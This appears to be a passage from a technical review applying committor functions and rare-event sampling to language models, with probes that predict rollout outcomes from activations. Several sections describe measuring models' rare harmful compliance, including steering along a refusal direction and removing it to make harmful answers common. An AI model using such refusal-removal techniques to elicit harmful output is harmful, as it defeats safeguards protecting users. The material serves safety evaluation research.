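The base committor is a martingale without guidance, so any predictable rise in it must come from guidance. Zhou and colleagues calculated how fast the expected committor at the next step rises as guidance is first switched on:

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[q^0_{t+1}\right]\right|_{w=0} = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\delta_t,\, q^0_{t+1}\right)$$

The covariance is over the possible next states. It is positive when guidance favours states from which success is more likely. It is zero if guidance favours all the states equally, if they all have the same chance of success, or if how much guidance favours a state is uncorrelated with the chance of success from it.

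Suppose two next states are equally likely and have committors of 0.2 and 0.6, and $\delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The covariance is 0.1. At $w = 0.1$, the formula predicts a gain of 0.01, which is almost exact. At $w = 2$, the strength in the main experiments, it predicts 0.20, while the true gain is 0.15. The formula gives the exact slope at $w = 0$ but only approximates the gain at realistic guidance strengths.

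#### The experiments

The main experiments used LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with about eight billion parameters, on 13 subtasks with 200 prompts each. The constraints included using a set of keywords, staying within a length range, writing with positive sentiment and avoiding commas. A program checked all of them except sentiment, which needed a trained classifier. The model generated each 64-token response in 64 steps.

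For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues recorded one guided response and stopped it at seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through. From each point they sampled 24 rollouts with guidance and 24 without. They placed the horizon at the first point from which the base committor stayed at or above 0.9 and the gain from guidance stayed at or below 0.1. They also required guidance to have helped earlier. The standard error with 24 rollouts is 0.06 at a committor of 0.9, so the horizon for any one prompt is a rough estimate.

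Across the 13 subtasks, 62% of prompts benefited from guidance, 23% succeeded without it, 9% did worse with it and 4% nearly always failed. The proportions were similar in a second model, Dream-7B, although the researchers did not measure horizons there. In the first model, the type of constraint accounted for only about 10% of the variation in horizons.

To test the horizons, they chose each one using half of the rollouts and measured success on the other half:

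| Constraint | Success with guidance throughout | Success with guidance until $a^*$ | Median $a^*$, as a share of all steps | Prompts with no safe point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | 82.8% | 81.9% | 0.22 | 27% |
| Ten keywords | 76.2% | 75.0% | 0.39 | 42% |
| Length | 82.1% | 83.7% | 0.16 | 27% |
| Positive sentiment | 66.6% | 70.8% | 0.30 | 46% |
| No commas | 86.5% | 84.7% | 0.24 | 24% |

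Turning guidance off at the horizon met the researchers' criterion of losing no more than three percentage points on all 13 subtasks. It improved the success rate for sentiment, so late guidance was harmful there. In experiments on keywords, length and sentiment, using a separate horizon for each prompt beat the best single switching time by 9.5 to 13.4 points.

The 13-out-of-13 result is weaker than it looks because it includes prompts with no safe point, where guidance stayed on and the difference was zero by definition. This was true of every prompt in one subtask, where only 6% of responses succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues counted only prompts where guidance was turned off early, five of the 12 remaining subtasks missed the three-point criterion, although those five met a looser five-point criterion.

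The horizons also did not fully carry over to new responses. On the 905 prompts with a recorded horizon, new responses that used it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 93% for full guidance. (The paper's main table lists 83% for full guidance, but the differences in that table and the appendix both imply 93%.) The researchers attribute most of the gap to selection, since prompts were included partly because their first response went well. The right moment may also vary between responses to the same prompt.

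#### What settles at the horizon

At the median horizon, 70% of positions were still masked for keywords, 78% for length and 55% for sentiment, so the outcome can become likely long before most of the text exists. It also does not depend on one particular token. When Zhou and colleagues overwrote a required keyword with a different word halfway through 100 successful responses, the keyword reappeared elsewhere in 96% of guided continuations and 92% of unguided ones.

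The covariance result explained little of this. For the prompts that depended on guidance, the researchers looked for individual steps where guidance measurably raised the committor. They found none for 97% of the length prompts, 82% of the sentiment prompts and 52% of the keyword prompts. For keywords, applying guidance only at the steps they found recovered about 18% of its total benefit. This was an exploratory test with 16 rollouts per condition, and the source of the remaining benefit is unknown.

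They also tried to estimate the horizon at a single point in generation from signals including the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions and a probe on its hidden states. None worked consistently across constraint types. The horizon depends on the difference between two committors, so this does not rule out predicting either one from activations.

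## Collecting enough examples when the switch is rare

Direct sampling becomes very expensive when behaviour B is rare. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, divide the standard error of an estimated committor $q$ by $q$ itself, which gives the relative error from $N$ rollouts:

$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}}{q} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nq}}$$

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million rollouts, and only about 100 of them will end in B. With 10,000 rollouts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no B at all. To fit a summary coordinate, researchers need examples of B even more than they need the probability.

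Language models often have behaviours this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

### Importance sampling

One solution is to sample from a different model, called the proposal, that produces B more often. If the original model writes response $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the proposal writes it with probability $g(y)$, then

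$$P(B) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{g(y)}\, \mathbf{1}_B(y)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B(y)$ is 1 if the response ends in B and 0 otherwise. A response that the proposal is 5,000 times more likely to write than the original model counts as 1/5,000 of a response. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the proposal can write every B response that the original can.

Angell and colleagues built their proposal model by steering the original model along a contrast direction for refusal. They kept it closer to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and by switching back to the original after a set number of tokens. They used pilot samples to choose the steering strength, the mixing proportions and the switching point. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities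 of around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses. The reference estimates came from 10,000 direct samples. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only once on average in that many samples, so the relative error of its estimate is about 100%. The judge's mistakes also matter more when responses are this rare. If it wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, it doubles the apparent rate.

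The proposal has to stay close to the original because the weights multiply across tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 400 tokens, the sum of these logarithms has a standard deviation of 2. If that sum is normally distributed, 1,000 weighted responses are only about as informative as 18 unweighted ones, because a few responses with huge weights dominate the estimate.

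### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses the original model throughout and divides a rare switch into several more likely stages. It needs a provisional coordinate, $\xi$, that ranks how far a run has progressed towards B. The adaptive version, which *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) analyses, chooses the thresholds between stages from the runs themselves:

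1. Start $N$ runs and continue each until it ends in A or B. Give $\xi$ its maximum value in B, so that every run that ends there passes every threshold.
2. Rank the runs by the highest value of $\xi$ that each one reached, and set a threshold that, say, the top 10% passed.
3. Discard the other runs. Replace them with copies of the survivors, cut at the point where each survivor first passed the threshold, and continue the copies with fresh random choices.
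4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the last stage is reaching B itself.

The probability of B is the product of the stage probabilities, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_K$. Four stages of 0.1 give 1 in 10,000. If the stages were independent, with 1,000 partial runs in each, the relative error would be approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.19$$

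Direct sampling would need about 280,000 full runs to reach the same error. In practice, the reduction in runs is smaller because copies of the same survivor share their early text and so tend to end similarly.

Splitting also requires randomness, so it does not work with greedy decoding. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead applies a form of splitting to prompts. The method keeps prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour and varies them to find the next set.

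### What a poor coordinate does

*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) proves that using the committor as $\xi$ gives the lowest variance when the number of runs is very large. In the same limit, the worst coordinate gives only twice the variance of direct sampling with the same number of runs, whereas importance sampling may have infinite variance.

This guarantee is less reassuring with a realistic number of runs. Suppose $\xi$ measures how blunt a response is, and 100 in every 1,000 runs pass the first threshold by becoming blunter in a way that almost never leads to B. Only one in 1,000 passes it by the route that does lead to B. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 runs include none that take this route, and the final estimate will then be close to zero, however many copies the later stages make. Occasional overestimates balance these underestimates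 on average, but a researcher who runs the procedure once or twice will probably not see an overestimate.

Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, observed the same kind of problem in simulated transitions. With a poor coordinate, the variance peaked at the transition and the estimates converged much more slowly than usual. Both problems disappeared when they used the committor as the coordinate.

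Pigeon and colleagues give a vivid example with a particle moving on a two-dimensional surface where the route between two states is shaped like a Z. Their simple coordinate measured distance along the straight line from start to finish. On the real route, the particle goes about two-thirds of the way along that line, returns to about one-third, and then goes to the end. Its progress through the middle of the route therefore earns no credit. They estimated the probability of a transition from ten repetitions with 100 runs each:

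| Coordinate | Start to finish ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Finish to start ($\times 10^{-7}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Learned committor | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Accurately computed committor | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The straight-line estimates are 16 and 57 times too low, and their 95% intervals exclude the correct values. A coordinate that measures a language model's current answer could have the same problem if the model reconsiders its answer in a partial response and then returns to it.

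### Sampling and refitting in a loop

Using the committor as the coordinate seems circular, because its value at the start of a run is the probability that the researcher wants to estimate. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) treats a known committor as a theoretical benchmark for this reason. Chemists avoid the circularity by starting with a crude approximation and improving it:

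1. Fit a rough committor to short simulations near A and B.
2. Use it as $\xi$ in multilevel splitting.
3. Refit it to all the runs, including those that failed, with the weights from the splitting procedure.
4. Repeat until the fitted committor stops changing.

Pigeon and colleagues began their loop on the Z-shaped route with 20 short simulations. They ran splitting in both directions, cut the resulting runs into short pieces, and trained a small neural network on the pieces. After four iterations and 60,000 pieces, the logarithms of successive committors had a regression score of 0.998. The final network produced the learned-committor estimates in the table.

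Agreement between iterations shows that the fit is stable, but the samples may still miss an important route. If there are two routes to B and the loop never finds one of them, successive fits can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Starting the loop from several different coordinates would be a useful check. Chemistry researchers can also start a molecule in B and simulate it back to A, but a language model's finished response can't be run in reverse this way.

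The loop can also run without splitting. *Relative Entropy Methods for the Approximation of Reactive Trajectories* (2025) starts from an approximate committor and calculates the committor and the trajectories between A and B together. It can use importance sampling to correct errors in the trajectories.

### Rare responses from a small language model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies transition path sampling, another method from chemistry, to complete responses. The model, TinyStories-8M, has eight million parameters and was trained on children's stories. It continued one fixed opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens at temperature 1.

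The study examined two observables, which are quantities computed from the finished text. One was the logarithm of the response's probability. The other was the automated readability index, which uses the lengths of words and sentences to estimate how advanced a reader must be. Very hard-to-read text counts as a failure for a model meant to write for children.

To reach extreme values of an observable $\phi$, they sampled from a tilted distribution:

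$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\, p(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

A negative $\lambda$ favours high values of $\phi$, a positive one favours low values, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each sampling step cuts the current response at a random token and has the model write a new ending. The new response $y'$ replaces the old one with probability

$$\min\bigl(1,\; e^{-\lambda[\phi(y') - \phi(y)]}\bigr)$$

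For example, if $\lambda$ is −0.1 and the new ending lowers the readability index from 2.26 to 0.91, the procedure accepts it 87% of the time. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method only requires that the model can continue a partial response, without access to weights or activations.

Dorman and colleagues increased the tilt gradually through ten values in each direction. They then combined all the samples, together with 200,000 direct ones, by giving each response the weight

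$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\lambda_j \phi(y)} / Z(\lambda_j)}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of samples taken at tilt $\lambda_j$. (The paper gives $\alpha_j$ as the inverse of the number of samples, but the standard method uses the share.) The values of $Z$ are unknown at first, so a program solves for all of them together. This only works if samples from neighbouring tilts overlap.

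#### How accurate the tails are

The researchers discarded the first 10% of each chain of samples and every tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much. They calculated 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains, because successive responses in a chain are correlated. For a similar number of generated tokens, the intervals in the tails were much narrower than those from 4.2 million direct samples.

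Dorman and colleagues also recalculated the results using only the first half of each chain. Some estimates in the far tails changed by nearly their full value, so they trust those estimates only to within an order of magnitude. On four other openings, the method usually reached further into the tails than direct sampling, but it did worse in one tail of one opening.

In their conference talk, Dorman and colleagues report needing $10^8$ times fewer samples than direct sampling. They estimate probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about $10^6$ samples, while direct sampling would need about $10^{14}$ responses to see one such event on average. The paper counts about eight million generated responses per observable, which would make the factor closer to $10^7$. Both factors are based on the number of direct samples needed to see the event once, rather than the number needed for an equally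 accurate estimate. The result also comes from a very small model and observables that vary smoothly.

#### What would change for a behaviour switch

Most behaviour switches have a yes/no label, which this method cannot use directly. While every response ends in A, they all have the same score, so tilting towards B cannot favour any of them. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting towards a graded quantity that correlates with the label, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. A provisional committor could also be used.

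A second difficulty is that the samples tend to share their openings, because an early cut discards nearly everything that made the response extreme and the procedure usually rejects the new version. For a switch that happens early in a response, thousands of samples from one chain could therefore amount to only a few independent examples. Chains tilted strongly towards unreadable text also often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a story filled mostly by the name of a character called "Trurururu". Dorman and colleagues suggest swapping responses between chains with different tilts, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

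### Estimating a probability without finding examples

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, asked whether activations could be used to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a particular token would be the most probable next one on random inputs. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but allowed each method to run the model only 65,536 times.

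Quadratic Logit Decomposition, an activation-based method, splits each recorded final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It pairs every part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

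Importance sampling over inputs was more accurate than the method based on activations, but both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because the probability of some outputs is easy to estimate even though no one can find an input that produces them. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that its outputs look random.

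*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, moved multilevel splitting into activation space by fitting a probability distribution to final activations and running splitting within it. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Splitting is unbiased only for the fitted distribution, so any error in the fit carries over to the probability estimate.

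Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates the probability of rare full responses. It uses a second version of the model in which the behaviour is common, such as one with the refusal direction removed. At each token, it mixes the two models' logits (the scores converted into next-token probabilities), taking a share $\alpha$ from the original. Researchers measure how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$, where the mixed model is the same as the original.

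If the rate were 10% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line would predict 1 in 100,000 for the original model. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the measured rate at $\alpha = 0.7$ were 2% instead, which could easily happen by chance with 100 rollouts, the prediction from these two points would be 16 times higher. More points help, but the straight line is an observed, unproven pattern. It could also fail if the original model's rare harmful responses are of a kind the altered model seldom writes.

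The developers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, using requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They measured how well each method separated requests that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 rollouts from those that produced none. Logit Path Extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it beat importance sampling. The factor of 30 therefore applies to ranking requests, and the estimated probabilities themselves may be less accurate.

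For fitting a summary coordinate, the important difference is what each method leaves behind besides a probability:

| Method | Examples it produces |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling of responses | Full responses with known weights |
| Multilevel splitting of responses | Successful and failed runs, with weights |
| Transition path sampling | Full responses with weights, often with shared openings |
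| Importance sampling of inputs | Inputs that trigger the output |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | None, only artificial activations |
| Splitting in activation space | Activations with no known text |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | None from the original model, only responses from mixed models |

The responses from mixed models are real text with known token probabilities, so researchers could reweight them by importance sampling. The artificial activations are less useful because there may be no text that produces them, and without text the model has nothing to continue.

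### Correcting the sample before fitting

These methods deliberately oversample B, so a coordinate fitted to their data without correction will give the wrong probabilities. Suppose researchers take 500 responses that ended in B and 500 that ended in A, from a model whose true rate of B is 1 in 10,000. If they chose responses only by outcome, a well-fitted logistic probe will overstate the log-odds of B by $\ln 9{,}999 \approx 9.2$ at every state. Where the probe predicts 50%, the true committor is 1 in 10,000. Subtracting 9.2 from the probe's log-odds corrects this.

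No constant can correct the bias from steering, because steering changes some continuations more than others. Each outcome then needs its own weight. For a partial response $x$ with a continuation $y$ written by the proposal,

$$q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}_B(x, y)\right]$$

The weight is 1 if the original model wrote the continuation. Some of Angell and colleagues' proposals return to the original model partway through, so the outcomes need no reweighting for any partial response cut at or after that point. With splitting and transition path sampling, the simplest approach is to keep the partial responses, ignore how their runs ended and sample new rollouts from the original model. This works well unless the committor is still close to 0.

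The mixture of partial responses may also need weights. Pigeon and colleagues show that some ways of fitting a committor have the same ideal solution for any set of starting points that covers the relevant states, while others require states in their natural proportions. The first result assumes the model can represent the committor exactly. A linear probe usually can't, so the weights determine where it fits best. Natural proportions would make it most accurate on ordinary responses, nearly all of which are far from switching. To study the switch itself, researchers can give more weight to partial responses with intermediate committors, as long as they don't report the probe's average error as its error in ordinary use.

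A steered model's activations include the added vector and its effects on later layers, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect the steering. Researchers should therefore run the collected text through the original model, without steering, and record the activations from that pass.

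## Predicting the committor from activations

Measuring a committor with rollouts requires generating many responses for each new partial response. A model that predicts the committor from activations needs rollouts only for training and testing, and its output can serve as a summary coordinate. Each training example pairs an activation $h_i$, recorded at the last token of a partial response, with a count $k_i$ of how many of the $n_i$ rollouts from that point ended in B.

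### Fitting the log-odds

The simplest model makes the log-odds of B a linear function of the activation:

$$\ln\frac{\hat q(h)}{1-\hat q(h)} = w^\top h + b$$

This is the logistic probe again, fitted to counts instead of one label per example. If the rollouts are independent, each $k_i$ follows a binomial distribution. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood and dropping the terms that don't depend on $w$ or $b$ leaves

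$$\ell(w,b) = \sum_i \Bigl[k_i \ln \hat q(h_i) + (n_i - k_i)\ln\bigl(1-\hat q(h_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The best fit is the $w$ and $b$ that maximise $\ell$. Activations have thousands of entries, so researchers usually subtract a penalty such as $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, which keeps the weights small and limits overfitting.

Suppose that 3 of 10 rollouts ended in B. The log-likelihood is −6.1 for a prediction of 0.3, −6.9 for 0.5 and −13.9 for 0.01, so it penalises confident errors most heavily. Fitting to the counts directly also preserves the difference between 0 out of 10 and 0 out of 1,000, which is much stronger evidence that B is rare. Converting each count to log-odds before fitting would give minus infinity for both.

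In principle, even one rollout per partial response is enough to train the probe. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that fitting a probe to single outcomes recovers the probability of success if the probe can represent it. Töpfer and colleagues trained their model of a chemical reaction on just two simulations per molecular structure. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to train on a few rollouts from each of many prompts and run large numbers of rollouts only for the test set, where each committor estimate needs to be accurate.

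Another option, which takes less compute, is to label every partial response with the outcome of the response it was cut from. But 500 partial responses cut from one response then share a single outcome, so together they provide little more information about the committor than one rollout would.

If there are more than two possible answers, the probe can have a set of weights for each one and use softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used rollouts to measure the full distribution over final answers in sixteen models. They warn against reducing it to its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are but not which answers they belong to. In one of their examples, the most likely answer changed from 12 to 18, which can't be detected from entropy alone.

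Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a probe estimates the average outcome given the activations it reads. That average equals the committor only if the activations retain everything in the text that is relevant to the outcome. If a probe can't distinguish partial responses with a committor of 0.9 from equally common ones with a committor of 0.1, its best prediction for all of them is 0.5, and more data can't remove the resulting error.

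### Reducing the fit to a few coordinates

The fitted log-odds is already a single number, but if it comes from a large network with thousands of inputs, it may be hard to tell what it measures. There are several ways to keep the model simple:

| Method | Form of the log-odds | Works if |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $w^\top h + b$ | One direction is enough |
| Narrow bottleneck | $f(Wh)$, where $W$ has $r$ rows and $f$ is a small network | $r$ directions are enough |
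| Sparse inputs | A weighted sum of a few features | A few features are enough |
| Symbolic formula | A short expression in a few features | The features combine in a simple way |

A bottleneck can represent combinations that a linear probe can't. Suppose a response ends in B when two projections have the same sign and in A when their signs differ. If all four sign combinations are equally common, a linear probe can do no better than chance, but a bottleneck with $r = 2$ can predict the outcome. Researchers can increase $r$ until the likelihood on new prompts stops improving.

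For sparse inputs, the usual penalty is $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Individual entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning, so features from a sparse autoencoder are generally better inputs. Subhnil and colleagues found some support for this when classifying why a model had failed a mathematics problem. Their classifier did better with features from a transcoder, a sparse approximation of an MLP, than with activations from the same layers. They suspect part of the advantage came from having 40 to 64 times as many inputs.

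The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of model. Mori and colleagues describe a study of alanine dipeptide in a vacuum that measured committors for 2,000 configurations by running 100 short simulations from each. The inputs were the sines and cosines of 45 angles, including $\theta$, which the standard pair $\phi$ and $\psi$ leaves out. With these inputs, a linear model worked about as well as a deep network. For both models, the measured committors clustered around one half when the predicted log-odds were near zero.

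LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to an individual prediction, showed that $\phi$ mattered most to the deep network's predictions near the two stable shapes, while $\theta$ mattered most at the barrier. A linear model can't show this change because it gives each input the same weight everywhere.

#### A formula for retinal

Töpfer and colleagues reduced a neural network to a formula. They studied retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in the eye, as heat makes it twist around a double bond:

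1. Train a network to predict the log-odds of the committor from the distances between atoms. Use its predictions to choose where to start new simulations, and retrain it on the results.
2. Train a second network on the same outcomes, with bond lengths and angles as inputs.
3. Replace one input at a time with random values and measure how much the predictions worsen. Only four angles made a noticeable difference, and all four describe rotation around the double bond.
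4. Use symbolic regression, an automated search over formulas, to express the log-odds in terms of these angles.

The best formulas with one and two angles were

$$6.22\cos\theta_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -5.76\,(\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2)$$

The formula with all four angles multiplies a combination of three cosines by the fourth cosine plus a constant. (The version in the paper gives the wrong sign in both end states, so it probably contains a misprint.)

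Using four angles instead of two lowered the loss by only about 8%. But only the four-angle formula matched the network's accuracy and reproduced how the molecule twists, mainly along $\theta_1$, then $\theta_2$, then $\theta_1$ again. The two-angle formula gave a straight path, with both angles changing together.

When a switch is abrupt, most states have committors near 0 or 1, and even a crude model predicts these well. A small improvement in average loss can therefore hide a large difference in mechanism, so researchers should also compare models on states with intermediate committors.

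In step 3, if two inputs carry the same information, randomising one of them may barely affect the predictions, so both can look unimportant. This is likely with language models, because the entries of an activation often overlap in what they encode.

### Splitting the data by prompt

Researchers should put all the partial responses from a prompt in the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring tokens in a response have similar activations and usually similar committors. Different responses to the same prompt also share a question, which may be easy or hard for the model. If a prompt's partial responses are split between the two sets, a probe can score well by identifying the prompt and predicting its typical outcome.

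The effect can be large. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests ways of detecting false answers to questions about scientists, with several questions per person. One probe on a Llama model had an AUC of 0.904 when the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, but 0.765 when all the questions about each person stayed together. Another method's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908, so the amount of inflation is hard to guess in advance.

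Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and its twin in the test set, and the probe tended to give the test example its twin's label. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split and 56% when the pairs were kept together. Researchers who used the random split to choose a layer could easily have picked the wrong one.

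*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) recommends splitting the data by whatever unit generates the examples, then checking that no unit appears on both sides of the split. For a committor, the unit is normally the prompt, but if many prompts are rewordings of one question, the unit is the question. Researchers should choose the penalty $\lambda$, like the layer, without using the test prompts.

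A probe that works on new prompts may still fail on new tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which activations would lead to a correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on questions from the same task that were not used in training, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. A committor probe could lose accuracy in the same way, though these probes did not predict a committor.

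### Baselines for a committor probe

A probe can do well on new prompts by recognising which ones are hard, without tracking progress within a response, so the average outcome for each prompt is an important baseline. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a critic, a network used in reinforcement learning to predict future reward, on about 5,000 partial responses to 1,000 mathematics problems. The critic started as a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its predictions were nearly the same as the prompt averages. Its mean error on unseen data was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average of 40 responses to the same prompt.

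Some of that error comes from the reference values, each estimated from 20 rollouts. When the true committor is 0.5, such an estimate is off by about 0.09 on average. But Chen and colleagues also averaged the outcomes of responses with similar activations, and this predicted better than the prompt average in every subject they tested. Activations therefore seem to contain information about progress that the critic did not use.

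Probes can also be compared with classifiers that use only the text. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether reasoning by Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters would lead to a correct answer. The probe had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum.

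They also used rollouts to find the point of no return in failed responses, after which the chance of success never rose above 10%. No single probe located this point more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the response. Locating it is harder than predicting the committor because it also depends on what the model writes later.

The type of training label may also matter. For the larger model, the probe trained on final outcomes rated 81% of the responses that had passed a point of no return as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of failed responses that had remained recoverable throughout. A good committor estimate should usually score the recoverable responses higher, but this probe scored the unrecoverable one higher in 76% of comparisons. A probe trained on rollout rates from failed responses did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in other ways, so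 the labels may not be the only cause.

### Predicting outcome distributions in Llama

The most direct test of whether activations predict rollout outcomes at individual tokens comes from Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They ran Forking Paths Analysis on responses by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct to ten algebra questions from AQuA. At each token $t$, they trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution $o_t$ from the activation. The probe minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the measured distribution and the predicted one, $\hat o_t$:

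$$D(o_t \,\Vert\, \hat o_t) = \sum_k o_t(k) \ln \frac{o_t(k)}{\hat o_t(k)}$$

This is zero for a perfect prediction. With two outcomes and the same number of rollouts everywhere, minimising it gives the same fit as maximising the binomial likelihood.

To separate information in Llama's activations from information in the text, they gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a probe on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's outcomes.

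| Source of the prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| The same probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Both probes did much better than the simple baselines, and Llama's own activations were the most useful. In later layers, the loss stayed low for Llama but rose for Gemma. Zur and colleagues suggest that Llama's activations contain information about its future decisions beyond what is in the text.

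These results don't show that a probe would work on a new question, because the held-out tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens. The probe might train on tokens 57 and 59 and then be tested on token 58, which usually has almost the same outcome distribution. Copying the distribution from the nearest training token would therefore work well everywhere except near a fork. Llama's activations also have 3,072 entries, while the main example is about 200 tokens long, so a linear probe has enough weights to memorise a response.

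The comparison with Gemma is more informative, since both probes could exploit neighbouring tokens equally. But Gemma is smaller and may have handled the algebra less well. A fairer comparison would use an equally capable model and hold out whole questions. The majority baseline is also hard to interpret. A prediction that gives one answer a probability of 1 has an infinite KL loss whenever another answer occurs, so the reported finite loss must involve an adjustment that the paper does not explain.

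#### When steering works

Zur and colleagues also tested whether Llama is easier to steer before its answer becomes likely. They used four questions on which Llama's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples. For a chosen answer, they built a contrast direction from 500 responses that ended with it and 500 that did not. For each token, they added this direction from that token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the chosen answer appeared than without steering.

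In one question about profit and loss, steering towards the correct answer, "3% profit", worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and almost never worked after that. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the chosen answer at 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

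This could happen even if the model is equally sensitive to steering throughout. If steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of the chosen answer, it raises an unsteered probability of 0.3 to 0.76, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.07. Steering success would then fall sharply just because the starting probability had fallen. Comparing changes in log-odds would distinguish the two explanations, but it would require far more than ten continuations per token.

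The steering direction also came from late in the responses, where the text probably already contained the answer, so the direction may partly represent the words of the answer rather than the decision.

### Predicting the current answer in Qwen

Zhang and colleagues used activations to predict $\delta$, Qwen3-4B's log-odds of an immediate "yes" against an immediate "no". When an answer had several wordings, they added up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Calculating $\delta$ directly requires only these probabilities, so a probe saves little computation. The probe is mainly useful for testing whether the activations contain $\delta$ in a simple form.

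The experiment used the original parity template, a reworded template, a version with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers, and a comparison of two sums. A repeat of the experiment used stricter templates. The lead is the number of tokens from where $\delta$ settles to where a parser can read the answer. The correlations are for linear probes on layer 21, with each response kept entirely in either the training set or the test set.

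| Version | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates | Correlation, same version | Correlation, trained on other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original parity | 17.4 | 3.5 | 0.955 | 0.77 |
| Reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 | 0.950 | 0.44 |
| Affirmative/negative | 17.2 | 4.2 | 0.929 | 0.73 |
| Comparison | 31.1 | 13.7 | – | – |

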